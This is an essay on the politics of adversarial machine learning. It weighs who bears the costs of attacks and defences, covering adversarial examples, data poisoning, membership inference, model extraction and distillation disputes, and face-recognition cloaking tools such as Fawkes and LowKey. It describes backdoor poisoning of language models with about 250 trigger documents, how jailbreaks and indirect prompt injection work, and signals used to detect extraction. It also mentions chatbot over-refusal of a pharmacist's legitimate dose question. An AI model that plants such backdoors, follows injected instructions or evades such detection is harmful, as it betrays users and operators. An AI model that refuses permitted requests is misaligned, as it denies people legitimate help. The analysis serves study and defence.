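# The politics of adversarial machine learning: who bears the costs of attacks and defences

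## Attacks, defences and the people they affect

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately make machine-learning systems fail, and how to protect those systems. In machine learning, unlike ordinary programming, nobody writes down the rules. A training program adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model gives acceptable answers on a stock of examples. The model's owner then runs it on new cases. Spam filters, cheque readers, face-recognition gates and chatbots all work this way. An attacker can therefore target the examples, the new cases or the answers, which carry traces of the examples, without finding a bug in the code.

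In some of the earliest work, researchers showed in 2004 that altered messages could get past the simple spam filters of the time. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective method for fooling neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their taxonomy, which is meant to give the field a common vocabulary.

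Most of those papers treat the person who fools a system as the wrongdoer, which is often right. But Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that both attacks and defences are political, since someone who wears a mask to fool a system may be a protester rather than a bank robber. Whether a defence is worth having then depends on whom it harms, and working that out requires knowing what each attack does.

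### Altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. The alteration, called a perturbation, is often too small for a person to notice. The attacker changes only the input, at the time the model is used. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a cheque that a bank's image reader reads as worth more than its written amount. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the best perturbation directly, while one who can only submit inputs and see the answers has to search for it, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 attempts with recent methods.

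Tiny changes to an input can be enough to fool a model if they all push its output the same way. Suppose a bank's fraud check turns each payment into 1,000 numbers, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02, and accepts the payment if the sum is above zero. A fraudulent payment scores −1.0, so the bank rejects it. The fraudster then raises every number that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every number that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change adds only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the total, but all 1,000 together add 2.0, so the payment scores +1.0 and the bank accepts it. If the numbers ordinarily differ by several units from one payment to the next, no single change of 0.1 would stand out. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving the total by only about 0.06.

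Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this in general form. The score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of each shift, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. Limiting ε does not limit the total, because n can be any size. Whether a shift of 0.1 escapes notice depends on the scale of the input. In their demonstration on photographs, each value changed by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. With shifts that small and the same average weight, a movement of 2.0 takes about 14,300 inputs, fewer than there are in a colour picture 70 pixels square. They also tested a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones. The shifts in this test were larger, at a quarter of the range from blank paper to full ink,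 but people can still read the digits easily.

Goodfellow and his co-authors thought that deep networks behave almost linearly around any given input, and that the same arithmetic therefore explained their failures. The claim of near-linearity is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it and found that a normal input and its altered version lay in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the line of attack than along a random line. The calculation is exact for a linear score but at best a rough guide for a deep network.

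Attackers outside the laboratory rarely need this mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which Apruzzese and co-workers examined 4,600 images that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring the pictures.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves wrongly. The attacker needs control of only some of the examples, not access to the running system, and that control can be easy to get when a model learns from the open web or from its own users. Poisoning either makes the model worse at everything or gives it a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of messages to Gmail to mislead its spam filter, which kept learning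 from new mail, so that later malicious messages would get through. Siva Kumar and his co-authors cite an experiment on a healthcare dataset in which poisoning changed the doses of a tenth of the patients by 359%.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would put the largest models out of reach. Gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, 13 billion weights is small by commercial standards,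 and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But if the pattern holds for bigger models, attackers will need about the same number of documents as training sets grow, while defenders will have more text to check.

### What the answers give away

Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker needs the record and the ability to query the model. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples from their training, so the simplest version treats an unusually small error as a sign of membership. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes a more elaborate version, in which the attacker trains stand-in models on known data and learns how their answers on training records differ from their answers on other records. The paper gives hospital-stay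 records as an example. If a model was trained only on patients with a rare disease, showing that a neighbour's record was in the training data reveals the neighbour's diagnosis. Clinical models are especially vulnerable, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), because they often train on small groups of patients and memorise more about each one.

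Language models with vast training sets are harder to attack. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran one of the strongest known attacks on models of up to a billion weights. In practical settings, the attack scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or contents by querying it many times. For example, if a firm sells credit scores by the query, a rival can submit many invented applicants, record their scores, train its own model on the pairs and stop paying. The copy only needs to perform similarly to the original; its weights can differ. It is also useful for other attacks, since its owner can prepare adversarial examples on it in private and then try them on the original.

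In model inversion, the attacker uses a model's outputs to infer what its training data looked like. Fredrikson and colleagues showed in 2015 that someone who could see a model's confidence scores could start from a rough guess and keep adjusting it in whatever direction raised the score. Used on a face-recognition system that guards an office, this method would produce an image similar to the training pictures of a named employee, but it would not recover the pictures themselves.

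A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of text-producing system behind chatbots, to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is an ordinary user of the service who only has to send messages, but the person harmed may never have used it. For example, a jailbroken model might write a polished letter in a bank's name asking an elderly customer for her password. In a related attack, indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model later processes for a user, who is usually the victim. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

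### The parties

Six parties recur in disputes over these attacks. One person can be several of them at once, and any of them can turn attacker.

- The operator is the company or public body that runs the system and chooses its defences.
- A subject is a person whom the system judges, watches or was trained on, usually without anyone asking. Leaving can be hard: Albert and colleagues note that Clearview AI, a company that gathered face pictures from the internet, required people who wanted to opt out to send in an image of their government identification.
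- A customer chooses to use the system, often pays for it, and can in principle stop.
- A researcher attacks the system in order to learn how it fails, with or without the operator's permission.
- An outside victim has no dealings with the system and suffers when it fails, like the recipient of the forged bank letter.
- The regulator writes or enforces the rules, and in doing so can move a cost from one of the other parties to another.

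### Four kinds of cost

As a working division, not an established scheme, the burdens of attacks and defences fall into four kinds. The first is harm from successful attacks, such as stolen money, an exposed diagnosis or a copied model. The second is the expense of defending, which recurs because a defence that holds this year may fail the next. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, designed attacks that got round 13 published defences. The third is legitimate use that a defence blocks or makes worse. The fourth is added surveillance, through the extra cameras, identity checks and logs that operators introduce to catch attackers. Defences reduce the harm from attacks but usually add some mixture of the other three burdens. The operator chooses the mixture, but the expense is the only part it reliably bears itself.

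In an office block with a face-recognition gate, the landlord is the operator, the firms that rent space are the customers, and the subjects are everyone who walks through, including couriers and cleaners. An intruder who fools the gate can steal the tenants' laptops. The best-documented real attacks of this sort hit ID.me, an American service that checks faces remotely. In the second half of 2020 it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for state unemployment offices, by people using masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. In a later case, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past it as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The money at stake was for public benefits, so taxpayers stood to lose more directly than the operator did.

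A landlord who defends a face-recognition gate against attacks pays for better cameras and for robust training, which teaches the model to cope with altered inputs, and can recover some of that money in rent. Tenants and visitors are wrongly turned away more often when the gate gets stricter. If 2,000 people arrive each morning and a stricter setting raises the share of wrong rejections from 1% to 3%, 60 people are stuck outside instead of 20, and none of them chose the setting. Defences can also hinder researchers, because hardening a model against membership inference stops them from checking whose pictures it was trained on.

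Surveillance at the gate also affects its subjects, the great majority of whom never tried to fool anything. Albert and colleagues sketch how it could grow, in a scenario they concede may seem far-fetched. Protesters wear masks, and the state improves its software. Protesters then turn to specially patterned clothing and glasses, and the state moves on to iris scans or to recognising people by their walk. There is no record of a state going through every step, but whoever runs the gate gains from measuring something that is harder to disguise, and the people measured have no say in the choice.

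With a chatbot, the same burdens fall differently. Jailbreaks mostly harm third parties, while model extraction harms the operator, because somebody else now sells its product. The operator pays for safety training, testers and filters (separate models that screen requests and answers), and presumably passes some of that expense on to customers through the subscription price. Customers also face over-refusal, when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. For example, a pharmacist who asks which dose of a common drug is dangerous might get a lecture. People whose private details were in the training text benefit from defences against membership inference, even if they never had an account.

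Chatbot customers are monitored too. To counter model copying, an operator can limit the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns in them, which means examining the queries of people who are copying nothing. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round these measures, so the monitoring may catch only careless copiers. Customers who object can switch to another chatbot if a rival monitors less, an option the courier at the gate does not have.

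## How operators, civil-liberties groups and regulators describe the same act

A courier whose only way into a building is through a face-recognition gate could try to fool it. In 2016, Sharif and co-workers showed in "Accessorize to a Crime" that printed spectacle frames can make face-recognition software misidentify the wearer. Vassilev and colleagues list people in misleading glasses among the "spectacular failures" that attackers can cause. Albert and colleagues give the example of a dissident wearing such glasses to hide from a surveillance state. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, count printed eyeglasses as a way for ordinary people to escape discrimination and loss of privacy. These accounts assume different wearers, so they differ on whether a gate that the glasses can't fool is an improvement.

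### The case that defences are political

Kendra Albert and Bruce Schneier of Harvard wrote the 2020 paper with Jonathon Penney of Citizen Lab, a Toronto group that investigates spyware, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft. They begin with Langdon Winner's 1980 argument that the design of a technology can favour some social arrangements and rule out others. His best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways between New York City and Long Island. Buses could not pass under them, which kept out people who relied on public transport, mostly poorer New Yorkers of colour, and Winner thought there was evidence that the builders intended this. Woolgar and Cooper questioned the story in a 1999 article whose title places it among "urban legends". Winner's argument still holds, because a low bridge stops buses whatever its designer intended. Similarly, an engineer who hardens a face-recognition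 model to win a benchmark also hardens it for any police force that adopts the method.

Albert and colleagues take the idea of legibility from James C. Scott, who studied how states govern. States replaced varied local customs for naming people and holding land with standard records that officials could read from the centre. Machine learning makes streets and crowds legible in a similar way. A police officer watching a march may recognise a few faces, while software can try to match every face the cameras catch. Albert and colleagues think this combination of legibility and scale explains why such systems appeal to governments, employers and landlords. People who never agreed to such a system, and cannot vote it out or walk away, are likely to resist by fooling it.

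Security engineers usually leave those people out of their descriptions. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a challenge to build defences for machine learning. Hava Siegelmann of DARPA said, "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived." Albert and colleagues ask in reply, "safe from whom? And deceived by whom?" Siegelmann's wording covers both an enemy soldier who hides a tank from a drone and a demonstrator who hides her face from a camera.

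They describe three attacks that people should sometimes be able to make. A woman who suspects that a face-recognition company holds her pictures can use membership inference to check, and the result may tell her whether she can sue. A photographer at a protest can alter pictures before posting them so that software does not detect the faces, which a project called EqualAIs set out to make possible. Someone who wants to know whether a lender's model relies on race or gender may have no option but to query it repeatedly until they can work out how it makes decisions. The paper calls this last case model inversion, but recovering a model to study its decisions is closer to what Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction.

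The race they imagine between protesters and a surveillance state draws on published research at nearly every step. The state uses academic methods to recognise masked faces and a free toolkit from Baidu, the Chinese search company, to counter patterned clothing. This could happen even if none of the researchers wanted surveillance. The Baidu toolkit could also help the protesters, since the paper that introduced it describes a toolbox for generating adversarial examples. The last step, from faces to gait, is the weakest, because a state could adopt gait recognition for its own convenience even if nobody had ever worn a mask, in which case robust software would deserve less of the blame.

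Albert and colleagues base their remedies on the campaign against commercial spyware, which authoritarian governments have used against activists. They want vendors of machine-learning systems to commit to the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Vendors would examine the likely effects of a sale, turn away governments with bad records and refuse to help clients harden a system against protesters. Products would log how clients use them and any attacks on them, and shut down when they detect misuse. Engineers would ask where their work ends up.

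Some of this fits adversarial machine learning badly. A log of the "nature and form" of attacks on a camera system at a protest is a record of what the protesters did, and someone has to hold it. The comparison with spyware also breaks down because a spyware company knows its customers and can refuse to sell to one, whereas much of the work on robustness is in open papers and free toolkits that any government can download. The paper acknowledges that the abuses it warns about have proved "difficult to overcome through voluntary practices". It offers the measures as a framework and does not claim that this would be enough.

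### What researchers assume about attackers

Some attacks may be desirable, yet specialists in attacks rarely build tools for them. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) asked why. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had just begun to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, good and bad. The four researchers searched the titles of all 1,918 papers accepted in 2020 and sorted the results by hand. They found 91 papers on attacks and defences, 88 of which had a statement. At least two of the researchers read each statement, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

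The assumption that robustness is good in itself, whatever the system is for, appeared in 62 of the 88 statements. It was absent from 11, and the other 15 were unclear. Attackers were portrayed as bad and defenders as good in 38 statements, while eight rejected that view and 42 took no position. Only five considered the ethics of carrying out the research. Military money supported 32 of the 91 papers.

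They conclude that most researchers at the conference assume that robustness is good and attackers are bad. Their figures support the first part, but 38 of the statements (43%) treated attackers as bad, a majority only of the 46 that took a side. The statements are also weak evidence of what researchers believe, since 58 of them mainly repeated their papers' conclusions. Three of the four readers had already argued in print that some attacks are desirable, which may have affected how they read the statements. They also left out membership inference, although privacy researchers regularly use such attacks as tests. The study is therefore better evidence that researchers tend not to ask whose system is being protected than that they are hostile to protesters. In one of the exceptions, Yang and co-workers observed that nobody can build a robustness method that works only in beneficial applications.

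### Tools for the people affected

Kulynych and Siva Kumar both worked on the NeurIPS study, and Kulynych had earlier helped to describe what the missing tools might look like. Protective optimization technologies, or POTs, let people harmed by a system resist it from outside, without the operator's cooperation. Kulynych and colleagues coined the term because most research on fair algorithms relies on the operator to know what the problem is and be willing to fix it.

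They make this precise with the economic concept of an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Let θ be the operator's settings and B(θ) the benefit to everyone the system affects. Even a well-meaning operator works from its own estimate of B, which may leave people out. If it chooses θ* from that estimate but would have chosen θ° had it known the true B, the externality is ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°), where a negative value means harm.

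Suppose a navigation app sends 2,000 drivers through a small town, saving each of them 3 minutes, and the traffic delays 1,500 residents by 5 minutes each. The app counts 6,000 minutes saved, but the true balance is 6,000 − 7,500 = −1,500 minutes. Leaving the drivers on the highway would have scored zero, so ΔB is −1,500.

The app Waze sends drivers through Leonia, a New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York City, when the highway is slow. The town tried closing its streets to outsiders, but this was illegal. Kulynych and colleagues took a map of its 661 road segments and calculated which ones to slow down, with lower speed limits or extra traffic lights, so that Waze would stop sending drivers through the town. They estimate that the diversions begin when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles an hour. If Leonia could make road segments take up to 75% longer to cross, the diversions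 would start only at 19 miles an hour. Residents' own trips would also be slower, and they expect that much of the traffic would move to another town.

Their other case uses data poisoning. A bank's model, trained on past loans, wrongly turns down some applicants who have little money in their accounts. A group of volunteers takes out loans and repays them, and when the bank retrains, the new records shift the model in those applicants' favour. An algorithm chooses a limited number of loans that the bank's current model would approve, looking for those that will most reduce the retrained model's errors on the disadvantaged group.

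In a simulation on 800 German loan records, adding ten loans, or 1.25% of the data, reduced wrongful refusals in the group by nine, or by seven when unrelated new loans were mixed in. The bank also approved more borrowers who would not repay, with a sharp rise from the seventh added loan. The paper adds that some of those borrowers might be worse off with an expensive loan than with none. The simulation assumed that the organisers could see the bank's training data or something close to it, and could find volunteers with the right backgrounds and the money to borrow and repay.

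Fraud is an awkward word for a bank to use here, because each volunteer takes a real loan and pays it back, although the volunteers hide their purpose and the bank bears the losses. Kulynych and colleagues expect operators to say that people are "gaming the system". They answer that they have in mind the people least able to cope with its effects.

Their list of existing tools shows how easily costs can shift to other people. Uber drivers have switched off their apps together so that the pricing software registers a shortage and raises fares, which makes up for low pay at passengers' expense. AdNauseam, a browser add-on, clicks on every advertisement to spoil the profile that advertisers build of the user. Advertisers who pay by the click would probably call that click fraud. A later survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), defines the field partly by the condition that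 such work should not introduce "new kinds of societal harm", which some of these tools would struggle to meet.

Kulynych and colleagues also acknowledge that when several groups use such tools against one system, those with the most knowledge and money will probably build the most effective ones. A fraud ring, for example, can afford better programmers than a tenants' association.

### The official vocabulary

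NIST's March 2025 edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is the nearest thing the US government has to an official vocabulary for these acts. Vassilev and colleagues describe their guidance as voluntary and hope that other standards will build on it. NIST is not strictly a regulator, since it cannot fine or license anyone. Binding rules on robustness come from laws such as the EU's AI Act.

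They classify an attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The possible goals are to make a system unavailable, to make it give wrong answers, or to get at restricted information. Systems that generate text or images can also be attacked in order to misuse them. The scheme does not include a person's reasons for pursuing any of these goals.

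The definitions are based on the operator's purposes. An integrity violation is an interference with a system "to force it to misperform against its intended objectives", so a protester and a thief in printed glasses both commit one. Misuse enablement means getting round "technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner", so a novelist whose crime scene trips a safeguard and a fraudster writing a fake bank letter both do it when they jailbreak a chatbot. "Privacy" covers the "unintended leakage of restricted or proprietary information", which includes a patient's medical record and a company's trade secrets. According to the same source, security specialists would ordinarily call the second kind confidentiality, but adversarial machine learning uses one word for both.

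One good reason to leave out motives is that nobody can infer them from a query or a photograph. Someone repairing a system needs to know which part failed, and the protester and the thief may have exploited the same weakness. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable, because this depends too much on how the system is used. Whoever runs the system must therefore answer the question Albert and colleagues want answered, and the people subject to the system seldom take part in the decision.

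The taxonomy does recommend some attacks as a way to audit a model's privacy. In one method, the auditor plants artificial records in the training data and checks whether the trained model's answers reveal them. Planting records requires access to the training data, so this audit needs the operator's consent. The woman who suspects a company of using her pictures would run a similar test from outside, without that consent, and the taxonomy classes her test as a privacy attack.

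### When the same defence protects everyone

Operators can fairly reply that most people want most systems to be hard to fool. Vassilev and colleagues describe altered images that have made self-driving vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made software read stop signs as speed limits. Such attacks endanger passengers and pedestrians who have no dispute with the car's maker. A patient also gains nothing if a stranger can find out that her record helped train a hospital's model.

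The usual defence for the patient is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the output of training, and so how much anyone can learn about whether the record was included. The limit applies whatever the purpose, so it restricts a lawyer looking for pictures taken without consent as much as an insurer looking for sick applicants.

Albert and colleagues agree with operators that a face-recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Operators conclude that they must defend against both, while Albert and colleagues argue that someone must decide beforehand whether to install the system at all and whether anyone should help harden it, because once it is running it will treat everyone alike.

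Which of them is right depends largely on whether the well-meaning attacker could get what she wants another way. If she wants evidence, she often could, because a court or regulator can order a lender to open its model to an examiner, or a face-recognition company to disclose its sources. The company can then harden its model without hiding anything that matters. This works only where somebody has that power and uses it. A protester who wants to avoid being identified has no such alternative, because no state that uses face recognition against a protest will license the protesters to evade it. A decision not to run the system would help her, and by 2020 several American municipalities had banned their police from using face recognition. Hardening is therefore difficult to defend in surveillance that people cannot opt out of, though it is easy to defend in cars and hospitals. Nobody can restrict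 a robustness method to good uses, so rules about where a system may run seem more precise than appeals to researchers to stop improving robustness.

### Extraction as evidence and as theft

Extracting a model's contents by questioning it can serve very different people. A novelist may question a chatbot until it repeats passages from her book, which suggests that the developer trained on it. A researcher may want to learn the rule a lender's model uses to reject applicants. A rival company can copy some of a model's skills by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

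Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese laboratories of "industrial-scale campaigns" to "illicitly extract" the abilities of its model Claude. By its count, they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories went through resellers who ran large networks of accounts. In the same month, OpenAI told members of the House committee on China that it had evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", as Defense One (2026) reported.

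Anthropic concedes that distillation is "a widely used and legitimate training method", which laboratories routinely apply to their own models. It objects to the use of false accounts and to breaches of its terms of service and its ban on use from China. Its post repeatedly uses the word "attack" but never "theft". Beyond its own losses, Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so others could use it for weapons or cyberattacks.

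The evidence is mostly Anthropic's own. The company attributes each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence", based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Its post describes these signs but does not include the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also argues that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models and therefore does not show that export controls on chips have failed. The company has long supported those controls, which gives it an interest in the conclusion. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains of its Kimi K3 model.

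Independent reporting supports the claim that distillation is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. It found that distillation from American models had spread from academic research into ordinary industrial use, with Beijing's encouragement. The article also notes that distillation is not illegal, is common in other countries and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

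The US government has used harsher words than Anthropic's post did. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require official assessments of extraction attacks and a public list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum on campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. The phrase quoted in the title of Ticong's *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to ‘Steal American AI’* (2026) is his. The memorandum named no company. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026), it promised to share more information with American developers and help them detect extraction.

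Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more careful in July, when he threatened sanctions over campaigns "that cross the line into IP theft". His wording implies that some distillation does not cross it. A US official told Reuters that in talks that month, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American measures as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation".

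So far there have been more threats than penalties. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese laboratory on the Entity List for distillation. American companies need a licence to supply foreign organisations on that list. The bill had still not passed in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass it.

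The laboratories' complaint resembles the one authors make against them, that somebody used their work without permission to build a competing product. The cases differ in important ways, since books did not come with accounts and terms of service, and nobody needed thousands of false identities to read them. But if taking someone else's work for training is theft when DeepSeek does it, a novelist may reasonably ask whether it is also theft when a laboratory trains on her book. She may learn that it did through an extraction attack.

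Anthropic's way of recognising an attack gives researchers reason to worry. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each, which a busy customer could reach, so the company learns little from looking at one account. It therefore looks for very large numbers of requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive wording, and content that would be valuable in training. A researcher who tests a chatbot for racial bias may send thousands of questions that are identical except for a name, which would show the first two signs. Only the content would distinguish her from an attacker, and a filter has to judge it without knowing her purpose.

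She would also face stricter checks before she started. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

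## Altering one's own pictures to resist face recognition and image generators

People rarely get to question a model trained on their pictures, let alone the company that collected them, but they control each picture until they post it. Since 2020, several university groups have released free programs that people can use to alter a picture before posting it, so that a model trained on it learns something false. In technical terms, this is data poisoning with adversarial examples, done by people the model's operator never consulted.

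### How the alteration works

A face-recognition model uses a feature extractor to turn each picture into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. During training, the extractor learns to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. To identify someone in a camera image, the system computes the image's position and finds the nearest picture that has a name attached.

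Suppose the map has only two coordinates. Alice's ordinary photographs lie near (1, 1) and Bob's near (2, 3). Alice alters the photographs she posts so that they land near (9, 9), although they look the same to her friends. A company copies them and labels them with her name. Later a street camera films her. She cannot alter that image, and it lands at (1.2, 1.1). Her labelled pictures are 11.1 away and Bob's are 2.1 away, so the system identifies her as Bob. If the company also has one unaltered photograph of Alice at (1, 1), which is 0.2 away, the system identifies her correctly.

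Real maps have far more coordinates, and a picture has many thousands of values to adjust, so tiny changes to them can add up to a long move across the map, as they did in the bank's fraud check. Alice's program has no access to the company's model, so it works out the changes using publicly available models. Models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, so the alteration often works on the company's model too, though usually less well.

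### Fawkes and LowKey

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020), a tool from the University of Chicago, made the approach popular. It searches for the perturbation δ that makes D(Φ(x + δ), Φ(t)) as small as possible while keeping the visible size of δ below a limit ρ. Here x is the user's photograph, t is a photograph of somebody who looks very different, Φ gives a photograph's position on the map, and D is the distance between two positions. A higher ρ lets the picture move further on the map but makes the change easier to see.

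In its developers' experiments, Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, however the tracker trained its model. They also tested it on commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++, using the face of only one person, a member of their team. They uploaded 50 altered photographs of this person and asked each service to identify 32 unaltered ones. The ordinary version of Fawkes fooled Microsoft's service every time, Amazon's 34% of the time and Face++'s never. A stronger version, which they calculated on models hardened against adversarial examples, fooled all three every time.

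The protection's success rate fell below 39% when more than 15% of the photographs in the tracker's collection were unaltered. The suggested remedy was a second account under another name, filled with pictures altered so that the model represents them much as it does the user's real face and confuses the two. This kept the success rate above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the photographs were unaltered, but it requires the user to maintain a false identity.

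Shan and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could use Fawkes too. They expect it to be less of an obstacle to police and government agencies that have legal access to their own sources of face pictures, so it would do little to protect a dissident whose government already has her passport photograph. They are also "under no illusion" that Fawkes is future-proof.

In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) compared Fawkes with their own tool, also called LowKey, on a larger scale. LowKey uses no target picture, and instead alters each photograph to move it as far as possible from its original position in four models at once, with a penalty for visible changes. The test collection covered 530 celebrities, 100 of whom had altered pictures, and the Amazon test added a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often each service matched a new photograph of a protected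 person to the right name. In the middle column, a match counts as a success if the right person was among the 50 closest matches, because police often work from a list of candidates.

| Pictures on file | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, 50 closest | Microsoft, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

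Fawkes had completely fooled both services with one author's face, but here it barely reduced their accuracy and had almost no effect on the list of 50. LowKey was also faster, taking 32 seconds per picture on a graphics card, compared with 54 for Fawkes.

Both tools left visible marks. Fawkes drew lines on noses or something like a moustache, and LowKey put spots on people's skin. When Cherepanova and colleagues made LowKey's alteration slightly fainter, the share of people Amazon's system could find among its 50 closest matches rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. Large photographs were harder to protect. In a small test with ten people's full-size pictures, Amazon's system still found the right person 32.5% of the time at LowKey's strongest setting. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest using smaller pictures and changing profile photographs less often, and concede that it may be impossible to fool the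 best systems invisibly.

The DARPA programme to make machine learning impossible to deceive helped to pay for LowKey, and later for a similar tool for artists.

### Why the collector moves last

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that no tool of this kind can protect people from a company that keeps the pictures it collects, because of the order in which the two sides act.

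1. A woman alters a photograph and posts it, and a company copies it. Nothing she does afterwards changes the company's copy.
2. The company chooses how to train its model after it has the photograph. It can study the tool she used, because a tool for the public has to be easy to get. She cannot see the company's model, so she never learns whether the protection worked.
3. If the alteration fools today's model, the company can keep the photograph and wait for a better model.
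4. Her face changes slowly. A model that knows her at 20 can still recognise her at 30, so the company can do without her newer pictures. If she switches to a better tool, her old photographs remain as weak as they were.
5. Her alteration therefore has to defeat every model that anyone builds while her face stays recognisable, whereas the company has to succeed only once.

If each year brought a one-in-five chance of a model that could defeat the alteration, the alteration would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of still working after ten years.

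Fawkes and LowKey stopped giving reliable protection within a year of their release. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested them on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities, repeating each test with 20 different people as the protected user. The tools worked against an older model, whose error rate was 55% to 77% for protected people and 8% for others. But the original Fawkes, released in July 2020, fooled only the model that its makers had used to calculate the alterations. An update in April 2021 fooled several more, though not MagFace, a face-recognition model published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a model adapted from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI had released in January 2021, the same month as LowKey.

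People who had relied on the first version of Fawkes could not regain protection by updating. A face recognition model misidentified people every time when all their pictures had the new alteration, but only 6% of the time when half had the old alteration and half had the new one.

A company that does not want to wait can get the tool too and train a model to resist that particular tool. When the researchers did this, their model recognised protected people as accurately as it recognised other people. They also trained a detector that identified altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall. They warn that the police might single out the people it finds, so using the tool could draw attention to the user.

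A company gives up very little by using a model that is more resistant to altered pictures. Such a model could be slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures, but the company can run it as a backup when its main model is unsure. Fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures then need both models, and overall accuracy is no worse.

Even a perfect tool would come too late for most people. Many already had unaltered photographs online before any of these tools existed, and a company can use those. One such photograph is enough to undo most of the protection, as it was for Alice.

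Someone who wears misleading glasses, by contrast, chooses a disguise after the operator has installed a model. This order gives her an advantage, though she usually needs to know a good deal about the model and has to be willing to wear the glasses.

The experiments used portraits of celebrities with the faces already cropped and aligned, which may have made the company's task easier than it would be with scraped snapshots. But they also favoured the users by assuming that they had altered every picture and by counting only the top match. The argument depends mainly on companies keeping their pictures and face recognition continuing to improve, and both seem safe assumptions for a firm whose product is a face database. Even so, a temporary defence could still have value.

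Radiya-Dixit and colleagues follow the field's convention of calling the user "the attacker" and the company "the defender", but note in parentheses that the company is the one trying to breach the user's privacy. They conclude that people need legislation rather than better tools.

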